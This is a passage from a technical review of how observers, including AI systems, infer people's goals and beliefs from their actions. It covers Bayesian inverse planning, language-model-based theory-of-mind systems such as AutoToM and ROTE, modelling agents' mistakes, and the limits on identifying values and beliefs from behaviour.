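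In a pilot study, five graduate students built with the full system, with a version that made no inference about their picture, and with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. They needed fewer steps with the full system and trusted it more. This is some evidence that inferring the goal helps a partner, but five people is very few. The task also doesn't test false beliefs about the structure, because both partners can see every piece placed.

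### Choosing which mental states to include

In all of these systems, researchers decided in advance whether to model goals, beliefs or both. *AutoToM* leaves this choice to the program. Given a story and a question, it does the following:

1. A language model extracts the events and proposes the fewest mental states that seem necessary.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each one, such as "Kavya thinks the roses are fresh".
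3. It estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as the probability of an action given a belief, and discards values that are very unlikely.
4. The program combines the probabilities and scores the result. If the score is too low, it adds a mental state or an earlier event and tries again.

The score rewards certainty and penalises complexity:

$$U = -H - 0.02\,m$$

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. *m* is the number of hidden variables. The program accepts an answer if *U* is at least −0.693. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, the more likely one needs a probability of only about 0.67.

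In one story, Kavya, a florist who wants to make a beautiful bouquet, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them. The first model includes what Kavya observes and believes, but not her goal or action. It gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, for a score of −0.733. Adding her goal and action raises the probability to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, because someone with that goal wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged.

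The table compares AutoToM, running on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the same model alone. It gives the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks and AutoToM's average use of the language model per question.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | AutoToM | Tokens | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Stories like Sally's | 77.0 | 88.3 | 9,800 | 32 |
| BigToM | Everyday stories like Kavya's | 82.4 | 86.9 | 6,500 | 14 |
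| MMToM-QA | People searching apartments | 44.0 | 75.5 | 14,400 | 31 |
| MuMA-ToM | People interacting in a household | 63.6 | 81.4 | 13,600 | 35 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about others' beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 | 12,000 | 36 |

The method helps most when a question requires reasoning backwards from an action. In BigToM, accuracy rose from 62% to 78.5% on questions that required inferring a false belief from someone's actions, but fell from 96% to 91% on questions that required reasoning forward from a true belief. AutoToM also did worse on ToMi's questions about where an object really was, which GPT-4o always answered correctly.

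Starting with the latest event saves a lot of computation. A version that always used every event needed 117 calls per MMToM-QA question instead of 31, and gained only one percentage point in accuracy. But using only the latest event lowered average accuracy across the benchmarks from 80.9% to 68.7%.

The scoring rule can favor a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer. In the corridor example at β = 2.83, the true-belief model assigned almost all the probability to the free gem being the player's goal, while the model with false beliefs assigned almost all of it to the locked gem. If the goal and the belief each count as one hidden variable, the scores are −0.043 and −0.044. The program would narrowly prefer the simpler, true-belief model, although the player's walk is about 2,000 times as probable under the model with false beliefs. Entropy misses this evidence because it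 measures only how decisive the answer is. The language model can avoid the problem by including beliefs from the start, as it did for an MMToM-QA question.

### Replacing goals and beliefs with programs

People often follow routines, which an observer can predict without working out what the person wants. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, therefore use short computer programs as the hypotheses. In their system, ROTE, a language model writes many Python programs that could explain someone's movements, such as "walk right until you reach a wall, then turn back". ROTE uses Bayes' rule to reweight the programs as the person moves.

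Each program predicts one action at a time. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so one wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a program. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. When one program is right and another is wrong, the odds shift by a factor of 45 toward the one that was right.

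The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world where agents patrol or move coloured blocks, and in a household simulator. It predicted the next action up to 50% more accurately than a plain language model, AutoToM, and a neural network trained to imitate the agents. When people controlled the agents in the grid, ROTE predicted their next moves about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive patterns, but worse at predicting moves in tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

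ROTE takes longer to make its first prediction than a language model asked directly, because it has to write the programs first. But it can run the same programs for later predictions without using the language model again, so it needs much less computation over many steps. The comparison with AutoToM is less informative, because the language models had at most 16 billion parameters and AutoToM depends on its language model for every probability.

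ROTE also differs in that it is used to predict an agent's actions rather than infer its beliefs. In the corridor, the program "open L, and if it is empty, go to R" correctly predicts that the player turns round, but doesn't specify whether the player expected to find the key in L. Jha and colleagues argue that predicting how someone will act could amount to inferring their beliefs, if a belief is just a disposition to act. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the programs match how people reason about minds.

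### Errors that language models introduce

A planner calculates its probabilities from stated action costs, whereas a language model's probabilities come from patterns in text and can be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, when someone looked in a container and took nothing, the untuned 405-billion-parameter model's action probabilities favoured the right goal only 21% of the time, well below chance. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it takes the likelihoods as given. The small model's correction raised the figure to about 76%.

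A model can answer correctly with the wrong level of confidence. BIP-ALM gave odds of 1.82 to 1 that Elizabeth expected to find a glass in the microwave. On a very similar question about Mark, who wants a salmon and is about to open a microwave, AutoToM gave its answer a probability of 0.998, or odds of about 500 to 1. Both answers count as correct, so accuracy can't show which level of confidence is more reasonable. AutoToM gets 11% of MMToM-QA's belief questions wrong, so it would be badly overconfident if it were usually this sure.

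Small errors in the likelihoods also accumulate across actions. If a language model gives a likelihood ratio of 1.82 where the right value is 1.2, ten such actions produce odds of 400 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

The language model may also fail to propose the right hypothesis. MMToM-QA barely tests this, because each question supplies both candidate answers. Two experiments give indirect evidence. Turning off the step that discards unlikely hypotheses lowered AutoToM's average accuracy from 80.9% to 80.2%, so the step seems to rarely discard important ones. In ROTE, replacing unlikely programs with new ones improved early predictions when the system began with a few programs but helped less when it began with many, which suggests that a small first batch often lacks a good explanation.

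Language models can also be sensitive to how a question is presented. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions that state a person's false belief and ask for the person's goal. The model scored 42.7% with an ordinary prompt, 5.3% when told to reason step by step, and 100% after seeing two solved examples. Comparing the probability of the same action under two hypotheses should remove some of this sensitivity, because any bias toward particular words affects both probabilities.

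The scalable planner's accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points when the questions were set in places such as a medieval castle and outer space instead of apartments. ROTE was less robust in the household simulator. Its predictions got worse when a language model first summarized the detailed observations, probably because the summary left out facts that the programs needed.

### What newer language models might change

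The false-belief scores in this section come from language models released between 2023 and early 2025. Over that period, plain models improved on MMToM-QA's text questions, from 48% for GPT-4 to 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Their scores on false-belief questions rose from 12% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The best Bayesian system scored 16 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 overall and 20 points higher on false beliefs.

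Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these gaps may have narrowed or closed. The 2026 robot study measured cooperation and trust rather than false-belief accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they have. A better test would give a current model the same questions with and without the Bayesian calculation, as the AutoToM experiments did with GPT-4o. It would also have to check whether answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and include open questions where the system must come up with the possible goals and beliefs itself.

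## When the agent plans or learns differently from the model

In BSIPS, the observer can explain a player's odd action by a different goal, a false belief about the boxes, or a random slip. If the player goes wrong in another way, such as forgetting that it needs a key, the observer may infer a goal or belief the player never had.

### Plans that leave out a step

Suppose a gem is behind two locked doors, and a player with one key heads straight for it. The player may not have planned as far as the second door. But a player who believed there was no second door would walk the same way, so an observer who assumes good planning and allows for false beliefs about doors would infer that belief. BSIPS can't infer it, because every state on its list has the same doors. It would assign a higher probability to a different gem being the goal.

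Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, built an observer that expects such mistakes. It uses SIPS, the sampling algorithm that infers goals from partial plans, with an agent who can go wrong at three levels:

- Goals: at any step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear".
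- Plans: the agent searches a limited number of states, follows the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. It judges how promising a state is by its distance from the gem, ignoring locked doors.
- Actions: the agent usually carries out its plan, but occasionally does something else at random.

The researchers tested this model on the Doors, Keys & Gems puzzles. In one animation, the player uses its only key on the first door on the way to the red gem, without collecting the two other keys on the map, and gets stuck at the second door. People recognised that the player wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. The model made the same inference. A Boltzmann observer, which assumes that the player plans well apart from random mistakes, lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment and raised the probability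 of the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key.

Across 16 animations, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgments of 18 people. In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which of five words it was spelling, and the correlation was 0.86. When the agent stacked "paer", both people and the model inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann observer rated "reap" more likely, because "paer" can be turned into "reap" in fewer moves.

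The model's advantage depended on the kind of mistake. For random slips in the door puzzles, it did slightly worse than observers that allowed only slips. In the block task, the Boltzmann observer did well even on planning mistakes, probably because the agent corrected them within one or two moves, which made them look like slips. People didn't need to diagnose the mistake correctly either. When asked afterwards, they said something had gone wrong in 70% to 81% of the flawed animations, but they correctly identified an action mistake only 20% of the time.

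### Agents who forget what they saw

BSIPS also assumes that the player never forgets, so once the player has seen that box L is empty, its belief rules out L permanently. In the corridor example, the observer gave the locked gem a probability of 0.90 after the player found L empty and turned right. If the player then forgets what it saw and steps back towards L, that probability falls to 0.54, even though the player still wants the locked gem. The observer takes the step as evidence for the free gem, which is also on the left, because none of its hypotheses include forgetting.

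*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent whose memory fades. The agent must look at an object in one room of a small maze, then walk to the matching object at the end of one of two corridors. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from memory. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly to what it still remembers and chooses sensible actions given the resulting belief. Because old memories can disappear, it has to recompute that belief from all its remaining memories rather than update the previous one.

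The researchers trained a separate agent for each of 11 values of θ, and the agents adapted to their own forgetfulness. With θ at 0, the agent looked once and went straight to the right corridor. At 0.4 it spent longer looking at the object, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. With θ at 1, it guessed without looking.

An observer who sees only the agent's path and surroundings has to infer both θ and what the agent currently remembers. The method, a *nested particle filter*, keeps a set of possible values of θ and, for each one, a sample of possible memories. After each action, it does the following:

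1. Simulate forgetting in every sampled memory, using the θ it belongs to.
2. Compute the belief that an agent with that memory would hold.
3. Multiply the memory's weight by the probability of the observed action under that belief.
4. Add up the weights of the memories belonging to each θ to get the new weight of that θ.

The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.009 after 100 steps. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the observer could not tell 0.4 from 0.6 for some time because agents with these two values often act alike.

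These results are good, but the test was favourable. The agents were simulated and forgot in exactly the way the observer assumed, and the observer knew the rules of the maze and the agent's goal. The observer would need a different memory model for someone who confused the two objects rather than forgetting which one they had seen. The study also doesn't show that an observer can infer an unknown goal and a faulty memory at the same time.

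### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A player can know where everything is and still be wrong about how the controls work. Suppose the player in the corridor wants the locked gem and is sure the key is in R, but thinks the left arrow is the control for moving right. The player presses the left arrow and moves left. BSIPS would then raise the probability that the player wants the free gem or thinks the key is in L, though neither is true.

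Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs by assuming that people act sensibly given how they *think* actions work. The value of action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where *R* is the immediate reward, *V* is the value of continuing from the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Standard methods use the real probabilities of each outcome for *T*. Here, *T* is what the person expects to happen, and the method looks for the *T* that makes their actions most probable.

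To infer what a person believes about a game's controls, the observer first has to watch them do tasks whose goals it already knows. One task isn't enough, because if the player is always trying to reach the same target, a belief that every button leads to that target explains anything they do. With several targets, the same belief has to explain the different actions the player takes to reach each one.

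The researchers scrambled a player's buttons in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. A standard method that assumed the player understood the controls failed to learn the player's rewards, while one that first inferred the player's beliefs about the controls succeeded. A third method, which tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than the second.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which they fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It used this to work out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls accordingly. With this help, people crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75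 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that people held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute. The observer would then mistake this planning limit for a false belief.

### Temptation and ignorance together

People can also want different things at different times. Evans and colleagues model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather take $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100.

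In one example, a woman wants to eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. If she doesn't foresee the temptation, she takes the shortest route and ends up eating doughnuts. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both paths look inefficient to an observer who assumes stable preferences.

Their observer infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and ability to foresee temptation together. It can therefore consider temptation as well as ignorance when explaining an action. For example, the agent may take the long route past the closed noodle shop to avoid doughnuts, rather than because of a false belief.

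People's explanations of the agent's routes depended on what they knew about her. One group of 120 participants had seen two earlier trips suggesting that she preferred the café, and knew that she was well informed. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

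In a further experiment, 50 people saw three trips by one agent, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model that included temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of people also thought so. A model without temptation gave the opposite result, a preference for doughnuts. The reported margin of error for the human result was seven percentage points, so it is compatible with people being evenly split.

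### What random noise can explain

β, which sets how reliably the player picks cheaper actions, allows for mistakes of any size. But the Boltzmann policy makes a new random choice at every step, while someone who has forgotten something keeps making the same mistake until they remember.

Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone leaving home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, she may have taken that step by accident, but if she reaches the bus stop, she probably forgot them. To use invented numbers, suppose that each step without the keys adds 2 to the total cost, β is 1, and there is a 5% chance that she forgot her keys. She takes each step with a probability of 0.88 if she forgot them, and by accident with a probability of 0.12 if she remembers them.

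| Steps taken without the keys | Probability if she only slips | Probability of forgetting and then taking these steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.0000000006 | 0.014 |

Forgetting is the better explanation from the second step onwards, because it only has to happen once, while a slip has to happen again at every step.

Lowering β makes repeated slips more probable, but it also makes sensible actions less informative. In the door puzzles, the Boltzmann observer fitted people's judgments best with β at 0.125, the lowest value Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that value, a player is only 1.3 times as likely to step towards its gem as away from it. Even a low β can't account for a player using its last key on the wrong door, because a move that puts the gem permanently out of reach has infinite cost, and the policy gives it a probability of zero for any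 β above zero.

### How repeated mistakes create false confidence

Because Ying and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of successive actions, a small error that always points in the same direction soon becomes a large one. Suppose someone prefers the café but gives in to doughnuts on two visits out of three. The observer thinks that people choose the option they prefer 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. After three visits, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 to 1, that the person prefers doughnuts. After 30 visits, with ten more to the doughnut shop than to the café, they are

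$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1$$

More data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. If the observer instead assumes that people choose what they prefer only 55% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 1 after 30 visits but about 500 million to 1 after 300. Random slips would not have this effect, because a person who slipped less than half the time would usually choose the café, and the observer would eventually conclude that they prefer it.

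Inferring the noise level from the data wouldn't help either. The best-fitting model would be of a person who prefers doughnuts and chooses them two-thirds of the time. That model predicts future visits perfectly, so the observer can't find the mistake by checking its predictions. Evans and colleagues make the same point about a smoker who wishes to quit, since a model can predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

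### How much a wrong model matters

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this kind of harm by simulating people with known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over chance events. An observer tried to infer each simulated person's rewards from their behaviour. The researchers scored the observer by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true rewards, so a lower score is better.

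An observer who treated the biases as random noise could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In the doughnut example, with even prior odds, the first observer's score rises from 0.69 to 8.5 over 30 visits (lower is better), because the observer has almost ruled out the truth.

However, an observer that modelled the right kind of bias did better than one that assumed noise, even when it had the strength of the bias somewhat wrong. When the observer modelled the bias correctly, a biased person's actions could reveal even more than a rational person's. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so the observer can tell which is true. In small random environments, every bias they tested except loss aversion improved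 inference at some strength.

Mistakes about which options a person had can be especially harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't properly assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true preferences, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite preferences. The paper finds that some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others.

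These are large errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors are safe. They measured the error by the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

They first prove that when actions vary continuously, as with the power of a thruster, even a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the actions the observer sees. In one example, a person acts as the model predicts unless their preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.001. In that case, they are a billion times more drawn to one very narrow range of actions. An observer who sees an action in that range and doesn't know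 about the quirk will miss the strong evidence that the preference is below 0.001. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so exactly, and the proof doesn't cover puzzles with only a few possible moves.

The second result gives a guarantee under an extra condition. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}$$

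The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, so that it has a single peak, and *c* measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues show that even some simple navigation problems violate this condition. When the condition holds, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error, but collecting more data with the same wrong model does not.

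Their experimental results were better than the worst case. In grid mazes and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred rewards. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and had an observer infer the location of the landing pad. The observer's model was a mixture of the imitator and a near-perfect player. The inferred location became more accurate as the imitator's share of the mixture increased.

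The two studies are compatible. Chan and colleagues show that strong biases can make inference worse than useless if the observer treats them as noise, while Hong and colleagues show that inference usually improves gradually as the model gets closer to the person. But Hong and colleagues study a single best estimate of a continuous reward, such as a position on the ground. When an observer infers which of two gems an agent wants, the answer can't be slightly wrong, so a small error in the model may change nothing or may reverse the conclusion. Hong and colleagues also cite a 2015 result by Owhadi and colleagues that two very similar models can lead to opposite Bayesian conclusions.

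### Adding mistakes to the model

The most direct remedy is to include the other kinds of mistake as hypotheses, so that the observer can compare the explanations using Bayes' rule. In the model of Evans and colleagues, for example, the observer infers whether the agent is tempted. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that modeling the right type of mistake matters more than knowing its exact strength.

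Each addition multiplies the number of hypotheses. Combining BSIPS's longest list of 5,940 hypotheses with 11 possible rates of forgetting would give 65,340, and an update that took 20 seconds would take nearly four minutes. Forgetting is also random, so the observer would have to sample. Zhu and colleagues avoid some of the work by computing the agent's policy for each rate in advance, but they consider only one task and 11 rates. Alanqary and colleagues ran their sampler ten times for each animation, with 300 to 500 samples per run.

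A richer model also needs data that distinguish between its possible explanations. Reddy and colleagues' method needs tasks with known goals, and they used 45 attempts by each Lunar Lander player. Learning a person's biases without first specifying what kind they are is harder still. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues tried to do this from behaviour on similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

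A simpler safeguard is to add a "none of these" hypothesis that gives every available action the same probability. Suppose the observer gives it a prior of 1% and watches the woman without her keys, who can continue or turn back at each step. After ten steps, this hypothesis is about 17,000 times as probable as the explanation that she made ten separate slips. The observer then has reason to distrust its other explanations, though it still doesn't know that she forgot her keys.

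The leftover hypothesis helps only if the behaviour is improbable under every other hypothesis. In the doughnut example, "prefers doughnuts" makes the 30 visits five times as probable as random choice does. With the same 1% prior on the leftover hypothesis, and the rest split evenly between the two preferences, the leftover hypothesis ends up about 250 times less probable than the wrong preference, and the observer has no warning that a hypothesis is missing.

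## Goals and beliefs that the same actions fit equally well

Even an observer with a perfect model of how players plan can't always tell why a player acted. Suppose one player in the corridor wants the free gem, and another wants the locked gem and is certain that the key is in box L. For both players, going left at each of the first two steps makes the total cost 2 lower than going right. At β = 1, both therefore step left with probability 0.88 each time, so seeing these two steps doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. If the observer considered the first explanation three times as probable as the second before the steps, it still does afterwards.

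The next action separates these two players, because the one who is certain of L opens the box with probability 0.79 and the other with probability 0.24. But some ambiguities last for the whole walk. When a player takes the free gem, the observer knows the player's goal but has learned almost nothing about where the player thought the key was.

### Probability times payoff

Decision theorists have a more general version of this problem. Suppose a player may open only one of the two boxes. One player thinks the key is probably in L and would value it equally from either box. Another thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the key, but would value it more if it came from L. Both would open L, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by that choice alone.

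| | Probability of L and R | Value of the key in L and in R | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 0.8 and 0.2 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 2 |
| Second player | 0.5 and 0.5 | 16 and 4 | 8 and 2 |

Both players expect 8 points from opening L and 2 from opening R. The Boltzmann policy depends only on these expected values, so both players choose each box, including the worse one, with the same probability. More complicated bets don't distinguish the players either. If a bet pays *x* times the prize when the key is in L and *y* times the prize when it is in R, both players value it at 8*x* + 2*y*.

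The second player has *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the player values the same outcome differently in different states of the environment. This is an odd way to value a key, but it is common elsewhere. A farmer who bets on a drought may think one is likely, or may need the money more in a year when his crops fail.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, they maximise expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, as Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains. Let $p_i$ be the probability of state *i*, $u(x_i)$ the utility of what the person gets in that state, and $q_i$ any other set of probabilities above zero. Then

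$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) = \sum_i q_i \left[\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,u(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket is a new utility that depends on the state. With the first player's numbers and *q* = 0.5 for each box, it gives 0.8/0.5 × 10 = 16 and 0.2/0.5 × 10 = 4, which are the second player's values. An observer could describe everyone who satisfies the axioms as having the same beliefs, and attribute all the differences in their choices to what they value. The axioms exclude a person who prefers tea to coffee in one state and coffee to tea in another, but they allow this rescaling because multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

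Choices can't show whether someone thinks a state is possible. A person who refuses free life insurance may be certain that she will survive the year, or she may not care what happens to her money if she dies. In both cases, the payout adds nothing to her expected utility.

Baccelli points out that this affects beliefs much more than desires. The rescaling keeps the order of the outcomes within each state and the relative sizes of the differences between them. An observer can still learn that a player prefers the key to a coin, and the coin to nothing, but may not be able to tell where the player thinks the key is, which makes false beliefs hard to detect.

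Another ambiguity arises if the player thinks that its own choice affects the odds. For example, an unlucky player might think that choosing a box halves the chance of finding the key there, but value the key at 20. It expects 0.4 × 20 = 8 from L and 0.1 × 20 = 2 from R, so it chooses as the other two players do. To match them on every possible bet, it would also have to value the prize differently from bet to bet. Baccelli shows that these changes in value can cancel out the changes in the odds, leaving choices that still satisfy Savage's axioms.

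### The assumption that BSIPS makes

Ying and colleagues avoid these ambiguities by limiting what the player can value. In BSIPS, the player wants exactly one gem, and every action costs 1 wherever the keys are. If the observer knows which gem the player wants, only a difference in belief can explain why one player tends to go left and another right.

Without this assumption, different goals and beliefs can again fit the same actions equally well. Suppose one player wants the locked gem, is 90% sure the key is in L, and has the usual cost of 1 per action. A second player wants the same gem but thinks the boxes equally likely, and each of this player's actions costs 1.8 if the key is in L and 0.2 if it is in R. Since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the two players' Q_MDP averages are identical for every action until someone opens a box.

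If both players then find L empty, they know that the key is in R, but turning right is better by 2 for the first player and by only 0.4 for the second. At β = 1, they turn right with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.60. An observer who watched many such turns could tell the players apart, but only by assuming that β stays the same after the discovery. If both players always took the best action, the observer could never tell them apart.

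An observer can safely assume equal costs in a puzzle, since the contents of a closed box shouldn't make walking harder. The assumption is less safe for a woman who drives home to check her stove. She may think she probably left it on, or she may think this very unlikely but dread a fire. An observer who underestimates how much she fears a fire will overestimate how strongly she believes the stove is on.

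### Separating values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how well the person plans either. They are interested in AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, to show that the difficulty isn't a lack of data.

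They explain behaviour with two components. A *reward function* scores each action in each state, and a *planner* turns a reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the observed behaviour π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

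Suppose a player walks to box L, opens it and finds it empty. We would normally say that it wanted the key and was wrong about where it was. These explanations fit just as well:

| What the player values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It would act this way whatever it valued |
| Each action it took, for its own sake | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding each action it took | It always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
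| The exact opposite of what we would normally say | It plans as we would normally say, but for the opposite of what it values |

These explanations seem absurd, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument runs as follows:

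1. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation that produces the behaviour. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the first three explanations in the table. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing the signs in the normal explanation gives the fourth one, so these two are about equally simple.
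4. The normal explanation is more complex than the behaviour, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

The first three steps are proofs, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. Without this condition, someone could design a language in which the normal explanation has a one-character name. The fourth step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe experiments on *anchoring*, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's values and mistakes would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

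The third step is weaker than it looks if the observer follows the usual practice of halving an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of program. If reversing the signs took ten extra bits, the reversed explanation would start out about 1,000 times less probable than the normal one. The first three explanations in the table are harder to dismiss because, if the conjecture is right, they are simpler than the normal one and so start out more probable.

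The Boltzmann policy in BSIPS depends on β multiplied by the cost, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. A player with β = 1 who dislikes walking therefore behaves exactly like a player with β = −1 who likes walking but tends to choose what it likes least. BSIPS excludes the second player by requiring β to be positive.

### What else the observer can use

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. An observer can't establish them from observation alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough for the observer to learn the rest from data. People regularly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. As a promising first attempt, Armstrong and Mindermann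 mention a method that starts with a model of a player who makes only random slips, then adjusts the model's planner to fit systematic mistakes. But as the previous section showed, a wrong assumption about the agent can make the observer confident of the wrong goal.

Watching the agent in more varied situations resolves many ordinary ambiguities. If the free gem were at the right-hand end of the corridor, a player who wanted it would usually step right, while a player who wanted the locked gem and was certain of L would still usually step left. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if an agent plans perfectly, observing it in enough different environments can determine its rewards, apart from harmless changes of scale. More observation can't solve the problem they pose, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

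An observer also cannot separate probability from payoff using the agent's choices, even if the agent receives new evidence. Suppose both players in the table of payoffs get a hint that is four times as likely if the key is in R as if it is in L. The first player's probability for L falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so it expects 5 points from either box. The second player's falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so it expects 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points from L and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from R. Both players are now indifferent between the boxes. Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same likelihoods, so they still agree on every choice.

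The observer can tell the two players apart when it knows what they believe. If both players watch someone toss a fair coin to decide which box to hide the key in, both should give each box a probability of 0.5. The first player then has no preference between the boxes, while the second still prefers L.

Knowing what the agent has seen gives the observer evidence about its beliefs that doesn't depend on its choices. This is probably why, in Ying and colleagues' experiment, the choice of prior mattered less for current beliefs than for starting beliefs. Jin and colleagues infer a person's earlier beliefs from this evidence alone, which requires the observer to assume that the person started with no opinion and noticed everything in view.

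The observer can also ask the agent about hypothetical choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) assumes that a person has preferences about hypothetical lotteries as well as real choices. Each lottery gives the probability of getting a particular prize in a particular state. For example, we could ask the second player to choose between having the key for certain in a world where it was in R and having a 25% chance of getting it in a world where it was in L. This player would be indifferent, because 0.25 × 16 = 4, while the first player would much prefer the certain key. Once the observer knows the values 16 and 4, it can divide the products 8 and 2 by them to recover probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

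The 2016 paper proves that this extra information can make the probabilities unique, if the person's hypothetical preferences agree with their real ones within each state. An observer who relies on the answers also has to trust that they are honest. Armstrong and Mindermann treat answering a question as just more behaviour, which could come from a person who reliably misreports their values. They add that even honest people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes.

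### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant may have to act before it has resolved all these ambiguities. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* picks the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. CLIPS, the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, instead uses the whole posterior. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

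$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

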